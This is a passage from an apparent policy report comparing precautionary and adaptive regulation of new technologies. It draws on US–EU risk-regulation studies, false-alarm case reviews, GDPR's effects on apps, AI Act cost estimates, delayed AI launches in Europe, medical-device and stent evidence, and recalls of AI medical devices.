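Regulators also need the skill to carry out the policy. Acemoglu and Lensman's sandbox requires them to rank sectors by potential damage, and the two-stage rule requires them to interpret a test correctly. In the worked example, less skilled regulators would have a higher *m*, more false alarms or a longer lag. Many EU countries have been slow to set up their AI authorities, so the same policy could work much better in one country than in another. Economists have used data on heart stents to estimate a model of this kind, but no comparable data exist for AI.

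Most of the models also cover a single country. A country that delays a product loses its benefits for a while, and may still suffer harms that cross its borders, such as deepfakes made abroad. It can also learn from other countries' experience with little effort. Each government therefore has a reason to let another go first, and if all of them wait, nobody produces the evidence. Competition for investment may have the opposite effect, leading each government to allow products sooner than it would if acting alone.

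Finally, someone has to measure the harm before anyone can learn from it. If nobody does, a harmful product stays on sale for all ten years, and immediate release is worth 50 instead of 90 − 4*L* with a small *L*. A pilot that can't detect the harm is worth even less (45.5), because it delays the benefits of a safe product and then releases the harmful one anyway. Two years of testing would fail in the same way if the tests measured the wrong thing, such as a hiring tool's accuracy instead of its bias.

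## How often early rules were mistaken, and what they cost

The formal models don't establish how often early restrictions turn out to be mistaken, and there isn't enough evidence from AI regulation yet to tell. The EU's main duties haven't begun, and China's regulator doesn't publish the services it rejects. Regulation of pesticides, food additives and vaccines has a longer record, which researchers have used to check whether Europe regulates more cautiously than the United States and to count the rules that proved unnecessary. Economists have also estimated what some of Europe's digital rules cost.

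### One hundred risks on both sides of the Atlantic

Wiener (2003), in *Whose Precaution After All?*, disputes the conventional wisdom, still common today, that Americans allow a product if nobody has proved it risky, while Europeans hold it back if it might be. As an example, he quotes Pascal Lamy, who drew this contrast in 1999 as the EU's trade commissioner.

David Vogel, a political scientist at Berkeley, thinks the contrast between EU and US regulation is real but fairly new. In *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), a summary of his book in The Regulatory Review, he argues that the US was usually stricter from 1960 to about 1990, for example on pesticides, car emissions and new drugs. Since then the EU has usually been stricter, as with beef hormones, genetically modified crops and chemicals. He gives three related causes: Europeans became more alarmed about risks than Americans did,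 American politicians split along party lines over regulation, and US agencies had to justify new rules with demanding risk assessments while the EU adopted the precautionary principle.

If Vogel is right, the AI Act continues a pattern more than thirty years old. But his evidence comes from prominent cases, which may be prominent because they are unusual.

Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, chose their cases at random. They searched English-language research since 1970 for lists of risks and found almost 12,000 entries. They merged duplicates and deleted entries that no government could regulate, such as a friend not appreciating a gift. They then drew 100 risks from the 2,878 that remained.

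For each risk, two researchers separately judged whether Europe or the US had stricter rules in each year from 1970 through 2004. A year scored +1 if Europe was stricter, −1 if the US was, and 0 if the two were equal or the researchers couldn't tell. They also rated their confidence from 0 to 3 to give doubtful judgments less weight, and they settled disagreements by discussion. Europe could be judged by EU rules or by the strictest western European country they found, and a state law could count for the US.

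Suppose the US restricted a pesticide in 1978 and Europe adopted an equally strict rule in 1990. The US would be stricter for 12 of the 35 years, so the pesticide's average score would be −12/35, or about −0.34. With a confidence rating of 2 out of 3, the weighted score would be about −0.23.

Across all 100 risks, the average was +0.04 with the confidence weights and −0.02 without them. Neither figure differs significantly from zero. The individual risks followed very different paths.

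| Pattern from 1970 to 2004 | Number of risks |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| US stricter throughout | 9 |
| Shift towards greater European strictness | 21 |
| Shift towards greater US strictness | 14 |
| Back and forth, or another mixed pattern | 12 |

The direction of the difference in strictness between the US and Europe never changed for 53 of the 100 risks. Only five showed the full reversal Vogel describes, in which the US was stricter at first and Europe later.

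Europe became slightly stricter relative to the US after about 1990. Between the first five years and the last five, the weighted average rose by 0.06, as if three of the 100 risks had switched from a stricter US to a stricter Europe. The unweighted average rose by 0.12, as if six had switched. Even these small increases may be exaggerated, because the team worked in the US and had more trouble finding European rules from the 1970s, which could make the US look stricter in the early years than it was.

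The scores depend a good deal on judgment. One researcher's weighted scores were on average 0.10 higher than the other's, a bigger gap than the whole weighted shift. This gap makes the overall average uncertain but matters less for the trend, because both researchers' scores rose slightly after 1990. Missing information also pulled the results towards a tie, because the team found no rules on either side for 12 of the 33 risks it scored as equal throughout.

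Two other limits matter more for comparing regulatory systems. The study counts rules from the date they were enacted and ignores whether anyone enforced them. It would have counted Colorado's 2024 AI law as American precaution from the day the governor signed it, although the law never applied.

The researchers also didn't record when the first evidence about a risk appeared. Their scores show which side acted first, but not whether either side acted early. A country that restricted a chemical in 1985 scores better than one that waited until 1995, even if doctors had warned about it in 1950. The data therefore can't be used to calculate a detection lag or a response lag, or to tell whether the stricter side was right. The study doesn't cover China.

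Vogel replied that he had set out to explain only important risks to public health and safety that businesses cause. Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013) tested this reply against their sample of 100 risks in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*. By a preliminary count, businesses caused at least 80 of the risks, directly or indirectly. All five full reversals were in that group, so they made up 6% of it, compared with 5% of the whole sample. Wiener and colleagues also object that the category is hard to apply. Vogel left out the risk of spreading mad cow disease through donated blood, where US rules were stricter, because he didn't consider it a business risk, although hospitals and blood banks are businesses.

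Their answer on importance is less complete. They point out that tobacco and fine particles in the air, arguably the deadliest risks in either side's work, have both had stricter rules in the US since 1990, though they admit that climate change is a counterexample. But they never weighted the 100 risks by harm, which is spread so unevenly that a few large risks could outweigh dozens of small ones. The sample is good evidence against a general European habit of precaution, but weaker evidence about which side was stricter on the risks that do the most harm.

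The two sides of the dispute agree about beef hormones, modified crops, chemicals and climate change, but disagree about how representative those cases are. IRGC's *Transatlantic patterns of risk regulation* (2017) likewise found that, within a single industry, Europe could be stricter on some risks and the US on others. European rules were stricter on antibiotics for farm animals, while US rules were stricter on trans fats, pollution from cars and medical devices. To keep salmonella out of poultry, the US allowed processors to wash the meat in chlorine, while the EU restricted washing and required detection at the source.

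The AI Act and the lack of a federal AI statute are therefore poor evidence of how Europe and the United States will treat the next AI product. But Vogel writes that American states adopted rules modeled on the EU's when Congress was deadlocked, and this pattern carried over to AI. Colorado's first AI law resembled the EU's high-risk tier.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Comparing how strict regulators were doesn't show which of them were right, and the best-known work on that question concerns missed harms. In 2001 the European Environment Agency, an EU body, published 14 histories of hazards that governments had been slow to control. They included asbestos, benzene, overfishing, mad cow disease and industrial chemicals called PCBs, according to Agriculture XPRT's *Late lessons from early warnings*. The agency wanted to know whether governments could have acted early enough to prevent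 harm, according to its second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013).

The histories show that missed harms can last for decades, but not how common such harms are. The editors selected hazards that had turned out to be real, so the collection can't show how many similar warnings were wrong. They asked industry representatives for examples of precaution that had proved unnecessary, but received none they thought suitable.

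In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) collected 88 alleged false alarms by searching the literature, much of it by critics of regulation, and interviewing experts from industry, universities and campaign groups.

Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* accepts a case as a genuine false alarm only if a government acted against a suspected risk, for instance with a ban, a restriction or a warning label, and later evidence showed with "high confidence" that the risk did not exist. "High confidence" means a probability of at least 67%, on a scale borrowed from climate science. Most of the cases in the paper's full list failed this test.

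| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| No government acted | 11 | Measles vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The remedy created a different risk | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Four of the 88 cases were false alarms, and Hansen and colleagues conclude that worries about false alarms are no reasonable argument against precaution. But the false alarm rate should not be calculated from all 88 cases, because they include 11 in which no government acted and 32 that nobody can yet classify. Counting only the 28 real risks and the 4 false alarms, the rate is one in eight.

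The 32 unsettled cases could change that rate greatly. If all of them proved dangerous, 4 of 64 cases would be false alarms, or about 6%. If all proved harmless, the figure would be 36 of 64, or 56%, though this is too high because governments had hardly regulated some of these products. The sample also isn't random. Critics of regulation supplied many of the cases and had good reason to pick their best examples of false alarms, so the number of real risks among them is surprisingly high.

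Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argues that the reviewers called many risks real without evidence that those risks had harmed anyone or could do so. He says they sometimes treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values, or a statistical association as a proven cause. In one case they relied on the fact that a company had contaminated its own product. His criticism matters because a case had to meet a much stricter test to count as a false alarm than to count as a real risk. Hansen and Tickner mention that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had placed only one substance in its category for things that probably don't cause cancer. They also admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

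The review also tends to miss products that a ban stopped early. It included a case only if somebody had complained about it in print, and counted it as a false alarm only if scientists had later gathered strong evidence of safety. Products banned early tend to meet neither condition, because the ban leaves so little evidence either way. Saccharin and food irradiation could qualify because people went on studying them for decades.

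The four genuine cases differ a great deal. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected Southern corn leaf blight, a plant disease, to ruin the harvest again. The disease returned but did much less damage. In 1977 the US required a warning label on saccharin, an artificial sweetener, after studies found bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later concluded that the mechanism behind the cancer in rats doesn't operate in people, and Congress dropped the requirement in 2000.

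The third case began in January 1976, when a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and one of them died. The strain resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the program that December. By then they knew of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths, and the disease was several times more common among vaccinated people. The feared epidemic never came, and the federal government spent over $100 million on the program and another $83 million on compensation.

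One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. This would have preserved what economists call option value, but the committee never properly discussed it. Some members feared that the vaccine would take too long to distribute once people were falling ill. Ford's advisers had reasonable grounds for alarm, but they committed to a huge program when they could have learned more by waiting.

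Of the four, food irradiation comes closest to being a new technology held back by regulators. The process uses radiation to kill bacteria and insects in food. The US Food and Drug Administration allowed it for canned bacon in 1963, then withdrew permission in 1968 after studies found that animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. The agency approved no new uses until the early 1980s. In 1981 the World Health Organization concluded that food treated with moderate doses was safe. One US estimate put the savings from irradiating a tenth of the country's poultry at up to $50 million a year. Some of those savings were lost because shoppers remained reluctant to buy irradiated food after regulators had changed their minds, and better hygiene could have prevented some of the same illnesses.

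Hansen and Tickner suggest that governments can catch over-regulation quickly, and that it may do less lasting damage than a missed harm. Their cases only weakly support the first claim. The swine flu program ended within a year, but the saccharin warning label lasted 23 years, and food irradiation waited about 15 years for new approvals. The flu program ended fast because it was visibly injuring people. Any harm from a warning label or a refused approval is harder to see, so revision can take a very long time.

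They also argue that false alarms spur innovation, since the one over saccharin encouraged the development of other sweeteners and the flu program led to better disease surveillance. But almost any large expense produces some useful by-product, and the argument leaves out what the same money and effort could have achieved elsewhere.

The US regulation of nitrites in cured meat, which was judged not to be a false alarm, may be the most useful example for AI. Nitrites prevent deadly botulism but can form cancer-causing compounds in the body. Regulators considered banning them in the late 1970s, but in 1978 the Department of Agriculture instead ordered producers to use less nitrite and to add an ingredient that blocks the harmful reaction. It then monitored bacon in three phases and helped factories that failed. Within a year of the start of monitoring, nearly all bacon was free of detectable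 levels of the compounds. The rule was precautionary because it came before anyone had proved that nitrites caused cancer in people, and partly adaptive because regulators checked whether it worked.

### Apps and venture capital after the EU's data law

Food and chemicals differ greatly from software, where companies can enter a market cheaply and most new products fail. The nearest European precedent is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It requires companies to have a legal basis for processing personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. Because it took effect on the same date for every company, economists could compare outcomes before and after.

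Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps, and that launches of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. Using a model of how people choose apps and how developers decide whether to launch them, they estimate that GDPR reduces consumer surplus, the value users get beyond what they pay, by about a third in the long run.

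Losing so many obscure apps could matter so much because developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed. If half as many developers try, users lose some apps that would have become popular, along with failures that nobody would have missed. This is an estimate of a loss that reviews of known false alarms can't include, because the missing products never existed.

The estimate has weak points. The Play Store is worldwide, so there is no group of similar apps that the law left untouched, and simultaneous changes in the market could account for part of the fall. The figure for consumer surplus also depends on the model. The estimate also excludes the value of the privacy users gained, although some of the apps that disappeared may have been collecting data that their users would never have knowingly handed over.

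Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared investment in young technology companies in the EU with investment in similar American companies, before and after the GDPR took effect. Relative to the US, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% and the amount raised in an average deal by 39.6%. The comparison accounts for worldwide swings in investment, but not for other changes that affected only one side. It also covers just a few months under the law. Investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would apply it, in which case some of the investment was only delayed.

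Together the two studies suggest that broad duties on every company can deter many new products, even when the law bans very few. They don't show that the law was a mistake, because neither measures the law's intended benefits.

### What the AI Act may cost

The figures for the AI Act's cost are still forecasts. In its 2021 proposal, the European Commission estimated that the supplier of an average high-risk system, worth about €170,000, would spend €6,000 to €7,000 to meet the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification. Together these come to 5% to 9% of the system's value. A business using the system might spend a further €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

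Those figures leave out the quality-management system, which is the largest cost for many small companies. The study behind the Commission's estimate put the cost at €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. Medical-device makers usually have one already, but a start-up selling its first hiring tool probably doesn't, and would pay more for it than the average high-risk product is worth. A large company can spread the cost over many products, so the Act could favor the firms that critics of big technology companies most want to restrain.

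In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favors light regulation, forecast that the Act would cost the European economy much more, €31 billion over five years, and reduce investment in AI by almost 20%. Researchers at CEPS, the Brussels think tank that had worked on the Commission's study, objected that this forecast misused their figures. Their highest estimate of extra cost, 17%, applied only to high-risk systems at companies that did not already meet any of the requirements.

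CEPS was right about the arithmetic, but the total still depends on how many systems are high-risk. The Commission assumed 5% to 15%. When appliedAI, a German organization that helps companies adopt AI, classified 106 business systems in 2023, it found that 18% were high-risk and 42% were low-risk, but it couldn't classify the other 40%. Companies with unclear cases have to pay for legal advice or comply as a precaution, even though the Act may never have been meant to cover their products. Clear guidelines would remove much of that cost without weakening any protection, so the Commission's delay in publishing them adds to companies' expenses.

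None of these estimates subtracts the benefits. A provider that checks its hiring tool for bias may prevent unfair rejections and avoid a lawsuit. The estimates also include some spending on work that a careful company would do anyway. They are therefore best read as the cost of the Act before counting the reduction in harm, which nobody has yet been able to measure.

### AI products that reached Europe late

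Delays are easier to observe than compliance costs. The clearest example is from Italy. At the end of March 2023, its data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, citing a data leak, the lack of a legal basis for training on personal data and the absence of age checks. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on April 28, after adding privacy information, a way for people to object to the use of their data for training, and a question about users' age.

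*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) used the ban as a natural experiment, comparing the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Over the same period, Italians made more use of tools that get around internet blocks. The ban therefore did little harm to programmers' output, partly because it didn't fully work. It also led to some changes within a month, a very short response lag. The study doesn't measure what those changes were worth, or how much the ban harmed people who were less able to evade it.

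Later delays came mostly from companies' own decisions. Google opened its Bard chatbot to American and British users in March 2023 but did not offer it in the EU until July, after the Irish data regulator raised questions. Meta paused the European launch of its assistant in June 2024, when the same regulator objected to Meta's plan to train on users' posts, and released a limited version in March 2025. Apple said in June 2024 that it would withhold its AI features from the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. European iPhones received them in spring 2025, about five months after American ones.

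Data protection and competition law, and the companies' reading of those laws, caused these delays, not the AI Act's high-risk duties. The companies also had an interest in blaming regulation, since a public delay puts pressure on lawmakers. A list of late launches therefore overstates the burden of AI rules so far, though it shows how older laws can unintentionally slow a new product.

Delays of four to nine months cause only a small loss if the product then arrives. In the earlier worked example, a safe product brings a benefit of 10 a year for ten years, so a nine-month delay loses 7.5 out of 100. In return, European regulators can watch what happens in countries that went first. The loss is much greater if a company skips Europe or a start-up never begins, and neither appears in records of launch dates.

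## Medical devices and medicines: testing before sale or watching afterwards

Some AI products reached Europe late, but medical devices usually arrived there first. For decades, heart implants and other high-risk devices reached European hospitals well before American ones because American law required more evidence. The US was the precautionary side here, and researchers could compare how the same products, often from the same companies, fared under the two sets of rules. This helps to show whether post-market surveillance, the systematic collection of data on a product's performance once it is on sale, can replace testing before sale.

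### Two sets of entry rules

Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over devices in 1976, after a contraceptive called the Dalkon Shield had injured several thousand women. The EU adopted its rules in 1993, when governments wanted to avoid another long negotiation like the one they had just had over food and drugs. The difference in strictness therefore had little to do with how useful or dangerous later devices were, which makes the comparison fairer.

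Kramer, Xu and Kesselheim (2012), in *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, describe the American routes to market. About two-thirds of new devices, such as stethoscopes, are exempt from formal review. Most moderate-risk devices take the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, usually without a clinical trial. The riskiest devices are supposed to need premarket approval, which normally requires trials of safety and effectiveness. In the EU, notified bodies could approve the same high-risk devices after more limited tests showing that they worked as intended.

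Europe's lead was large only for devices that needed premarket approval in the US. In one study that Kramer and colleagues reviewed, all 23 such devices approved in both places were approved first in Europe, on average 3.5 years earlier. For 510(k) devices, another study found a lead of about four months, which had fallen to 18 days by 2010. Industry consultants produced both sets of figures, and some of the dates were estimates.

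Kramer and colleagues point out that counting recalls is a poor way to compare the two systems. In one American count, companies recalled 0.85% of devices that had gone through premarket approval and 0.16% of those that had taken the lighter 510(k) route. The FDA reserves premarket approval for the most dangerous devices, so the higher recall rate doesn't show that the stricter route made devices worse. A useful comparison has to separate the effect of the rule from the kind of product it covers.

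### Alerts by place of first approval

*Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes* (Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues, 2016) compared 309 new heart, orthopedic and neurological devices approved in the EU between 2005 and 2010, according to whether they were approved first in the EU or the US. A search of regulators' databases up to January 2016 found safety alerts or recalls for 62 of the 232 devices approved first in the EU (27%) and 11 of the 77 approved first in the US (14%).

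After adjustment for time, medical field, regulatory route and company size, the hazard ratio was 2.9. At any given time after approval, a device first approved in Europe was almost three times as likely to receive an alert or recall. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 6.2, so the gap is probably real but its size is very uncertain.

The adjustment can't fully account for companies choosing where to launch, and a company with a risky or unproven design had good reason to start in Europe. Of the 232 devices, 103 had not been approved by the FDA, and some of those may have been weaker products from the beginning. This selection matters a great deal in judging whether European review made a given device more dangerous, but less to a regulator choosing between entry rules, because a loose rule that attracts risky products still exposes patients to them.

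Missing data may bias the comparison in the opposite direction. The EU had no public register of recalls, so the team probably missed more alerts for devices sold only in Europe than for devices sold in the US.

The Boston Consulting Group had already found no difference in recalls between Europe and the United States for devices sold in both. The FDA responded by listing 12 devices that Europe had approved and it had not, four of which had seriously harmed patients. Neither comparison is very persuasive, because the first leaves out devices that the FDA kept off the market and the second uses examples that the FDA picked itself.

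Hwang and colleagues didn't measure what European patients gained from earlier access. According to TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*, the median gap for devices that needed a new premarket approval was 36.3 months. That is a long wait for a patient with no other good treatment. Whether it was worth it depends on how much doctors learned from the extra testing, and measuring that requires a different kind of study.

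### What doctors learned about stents

A coronary stent is a small mesh tube that holds a blocked heart artery open. Grennan and Town (2019), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, collected monthly prices and purchases of stents from 2004 to 2013 at 372 American hospitals and 416 hospitals in five European countries.

| | EU | US |
|---|---|---|
| Stents on sale in an average month | 39 | 11 |
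| Stents on sale at any time, 2004–2013 | 109 | 21 |
| Share with a published trial before approval | 20% | 86% |
| Median number of patients in those trials | 280 | 1,313 |
| Median total length of those trials | 19 months | 28 months |

European doctors got stents sold in both Europe and the US ten months earlier on average than American doctors did, and 17 months earlier for the more advanced stents that release a drug. About a quarter of the stents European doctors used never reached the US.

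To test whether doctors learned from the American trials, Grennan and Town compared stents sold in Europe that were in US trials at the time with stents sold there that were not. Doctors were equally uncertain about both groups at first. Over the next two years, European doctors used the stents in US trials more, and their use became steadier, as it would if doctors were learning which ones worked. Use of the other stents barely changed.

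A trial could also hurt a device's sales. The CoStar stent looked promising in small early studies, but its European sales collapsed after the full American trial found it less effective than its rivals. Grennan and Town also checked artery-opening balloons, which faced similar rules in Europe and the United States, and found no sign of learning. This makes it less likely that better marketing explains the stent result.

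The most important finding for adaptive regulation is that European doctors learned almost nothing from using the stents, because nobody systematically linked each of the thousands of stents to what happened to the patient afterwards. A product can be on sale for years without producing evidence about how well it works. The EU in effect chose early release without the surveillance that would justify it, and relied on American trials instead. If the US had dropped its extra testing, the model predicts that the benefit of stents in Europe, after costs, would have fallen by 6.4%.

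Testing also helped companies sell stents. The model predicts that without any trials, only 12.5% of patients examined for blocked arteries would have received a stent, compared with 24% under the EU's light testing, because cautious doctors avoid products they can't judge. The GDPR studies found that broad rules drove products away, but the stent rules produced information that made doctors more willing to use the products that remained.

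The best policy in the model requires 16 to 17 more months of trials than the EU did, which is close to the actual American rules. This would raise the total benefit by 4% to 6%. If Europe continues to learn from American trials, the gain falls to between 1% and 3%, so part of Europe's leniency was sensible because it could rely on those trials.

If doctors could learn as much from surveillance of ordinary use as from a trial, at no extra cost, the total benefit would be 15% to 18% higher than with testing before sale alone, and no extra trials would be needed before sale. This is close to a best case. Ordinary use lacks a trial's random assignment, so it is harder to tell whether the stent or the choice of patient caused a result, and collecting the data costs money. But millions of uses can reveal rare problems that a trial would miss.

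Even compulsory surveillance often doesn't happen. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* (Damkjær, Elkjær and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that only about a third of the studies the FDA ordered companies to carry out after approval were complete and published within eight to ten years. An expert interviewed in one of the reviewed papers said the incentive to run a proper trial after approval was "so low". McCray and colleagues similarly found agencies that promised to review their rules and didn't.

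There are two limits on applying the stent results to AI. Every stent in the data had passed similar basic safety checks, so the study doesn't show what would happen without those checks. Also, heart specialists read trial results and attend conferences, but most people who use a chatbot or apply for a job through a hiring tool do neither, so published test results may matter less for them unless a regulator or buyer acts on the results.

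The benefit of testing also depends on how much products vary in quality. When Grennan and Town assumed that new stents varied half as much in quality, extra trials were hardly worth having. When they assumed twice as much variation, the gain rose to between 10% and 13%. The case for testing before sale is therefore strongest for AI products that differ greatly in quality in ways buyers can't see.

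### Medicines approved quickly and medicines approved on thin evidence

Medicines face large trials in both Europe and the United States, but the FDA approves some much faster than others. Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. They counted safety withdrawals, new boxed warnings (the most serious kind on an American label) and other official safety announcements.

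Of the 222 medicines, 71 (32%) had at least one such event, although only three products left the market. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years. This period includes any time before the first patient was harmed as well as the detection and response lags, so it doesn't directly measure either lag. But the findings show that testing before sale leaves some serious risks undiscovered, even under one of the world's stricter regulators.

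Medicines that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many safety events as the others, so speed itself wasn't the problem. Safety events were about 90% more frequent among medicines approved shortly before a legal deadline, and more than twice as frequent under accelerated approval. Accelerated approval lets a company rely on an indirect sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumor, and confirm the benefit later.

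The most likely explanation is that the FDA decides quickly when the evidence is clear and takes longer when it isn't. A deadline may then push reviewers into approving a doubtful case. The study can't prove this, because the FDA didn't assign medicines to fast or slow review at random, and it may watch some kinds of medicine more closely after approval. Still, the pattern suggests that AI regulators should worry less about how long a review takes than about the evidence the company supplies.

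### The EU's stricter device law

By the 2010s the EU had seen several device scandals, including metal hip joints that failed early and breast implants that a French company had filled with industrial silicone. In 2017 it adopted the Medical Device Regulation, which required more clinical evidence for high-risk devices, more follow-up after sale and a public database. Writing for the LSE, Grennan and Town called the tougher clinical requirements a step in the right direction, at least on the evidence from stents.

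The law also required new certificates for products that had been on sale for years. Notified bodies had to be approved again before they could issue any. Grennan and Town counted more than 70 of these bodies under the old rules, but only 36 had approval under the new law by early 2023. By October 2022, notified bodies had received about 8,100 applications and issued about 2,000 certificates, while more than 20,000 old certificates were due to lapse by May 2024. Doctors and manufacturers warned that hospitals would lose devices they relied on.

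| Requirement | Original date | Later date |
|---|---|---|
| New rules begin to apply | May 2020 | May 2021 |
| High-risk devices with old certificates must comply | May 2024 | December 2027 |
| Lower-risk devices with old certificates must comply | May 2024 | December 2028 |
| Companies must use the public database | 2020 | May 2026, for the first four of its six parts |

The pandemic was the official reason for the first postponement, and the 2023 extension was a response to the shortage of capacity. The Commission proposed the extension in January, and it entered into force about ten weeks later, compared with 250 days for the Digital Omnibus. The first four parts of the database did not include the one for reports of serious incidents, so the law's improvements in surveillance took effect later than its paperwork requirements.

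The AI Act later had the same shortage of organisations to carry it out. Both laws exempt some older products until their design changes significantly.

The device extension was better than the Omnibus delay in one respect, however. A manufacturer got the extra time only if it applied to a notified body by May 2024 and signed a contract by that September, whereas the Omnibus gave the same delay to everyone, including companies that had done nothing.

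The precedent doesn't show that stricter testing was a mistake. Much of the queue came from renewing certificates for products with long records, and regulators learn much less from that than from a trial of a new product. Vague standards made the queue worse. A consultant quoted in one of the papers that Damkjær and colleagues reviewed said that "no one knows" when clinical evidence is sufficient under the new law.

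An official evaluation of the EU's device rules later found unnecessary costs, administrative bottlenecks and delays in patients' access to devices (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026, for the European Parliament's research service). On December 16, 2025, the Commission proposed a revision that would end the fixed five-year cycle of recertification (Trevino, *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*) and set time limits for assessments (EPR, *European Commission proposes a Regulation to simplify rules*). Parliament's health committee kept most of the proposal (RAPS, *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*), and Parliament was due to vote in December 2026 (Redacción Médica, *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos*, 2026).

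This is a rare case of the EU revising the requirements of a strict technology law after seeing it work badly, which it has not yet had to do with AI. The shortage was clear from the figures for October 2022, but the proposal came more than three years later. Moving a deadline took ten weeks, while changing the law's requirements has taken far longer, so we can infer little about how quickly the EU can change a law's requirements from how quickly it can change its dates.

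The revision would also move medical devices to the part of the AI Act's Annex I where the Act applies only indirectly, as the Omnibus did with machinery. The device law would then contain most of the AI requirements for medical products.

### Recalls of AI devices

The US clears nearly all medical AI through 510(k), a looser route that lets a company rely on its device's similarity to an older product instead of running a trial. The FDA had cleared 1,357 AI devices, 78% of them in radiology, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026). If the older product had never been properly tested either, the devices cleared on the basis of it had the same gap in evidence.

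Two studies have examined whether the untested devices fail more often. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched the FDA's list of AI devices to its recall database. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) did much the same with a different statistical model. A recall here can mean correcting a device or removing it from use.

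| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI devices | 950 | 903 |
| Devices recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Timing | 43% of 182 recalls came within a year of clearance | Median of 458 days from approval to recall |
| Link with testing | Odds of recall 2.8 times as high without reported validation | 7.8% recalled without a clinical study, 2.6% with one |

Lee and colleagues report that the share of recalls within the first year was about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. More than half of the recalls concerned diagnostic or measurement errors, which a test on real patients' data might have caught. In *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) traced 42% of 162 recalls of AI devices to software design, compared with 7% of recalls of other 510(k) devices.

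The link between testing and recalls is weaker than the table suggests. Ren and colleagues found that recalls were far more common when the software was part of a physical device (12.1%) than when it stood alone (2.1%), so some recalls may have had little to do with AI. After adjusting for such differences, they estimated that devices with missing information about a clinical study had 1.4 times the recall rate of those with a study. The 95% range was 0.84 to 3.5, which includes 1, or no difference. Publicly traded companies accounted for 92% of the recalls that Lee and colleagues counted, perhaps because their products are more widely used and faults are therefore more likely to be found.

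Both studies cover only problems that someone noticed and labeled a recall. Lee and colleagues left out software updates that companies hadn't labeled as recalls, although such updates are an easy way to fix an algorithm. A low recall rate for AI devices could mean that the devices are safe, that nobody is checking their answers, or that companies are fixing them without announcing it.

### Approving software changes in advance

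Device law developed around products that stay the same after approval. An AI developer may want to retrain its model every few months, and a full review of each version would delay good changes as well as bad ones. In December 2022 Congress explicitly authorized the FDA to approve planned changes in advance, through a "predetermined change control plan", and the agency published its final guidance on these plans for AI software two years later.

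Suppose a company sells software that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. With its application, it submits a plan in three parts:

1. A description of the changes it expects to make, such as retraining the model on images from new types of scanner.
2. A protocol for making them, which covers the data it will use, the tests each new version must pass and how it will inform hospitals.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the protocol controls those risks.

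The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The company then doesn't have to apply again to release an update that fits the plan and passes the tests. If it wants the software to detect pneumonia as well, it will normally need a new review. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, changes that a provider has set out in its original conformity assessment don't trigger another one.

This is one of the few existing rules that are both precautionary and adaptive for the same AI product. The company must prove its case before sale, but the proof covers a range of future versions. The rule should shorten the time between discovering a fault and correcting it, if the correction fits the plan.

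But the plan does not ensure that anyone finds the fault. A company can pass every test in its protocol while the software performs badly for a group of patients missing from the test data. The stent market had the same weakness, because doctors could act quickly on new evidence but nobody was producing it from ordinary use. It is also too early to judge the plans by their results, because the recall data in both studies end before the FDA issued its final guidance.

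Lee and colleagues suggest time-limited clearances, which would lapse unless the company supplied confirming data. The threat of losing the right to sell would be a much stronger incentive to finish follow-up studies than the FDA's existing orders for them have been. But the regulator would need enough staff to judge the results before each clearance ran out. Europe set expiry dates for device certificates without enough staff to review them, which led to a queue.

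## What pilots and sandboxes have taught regulators

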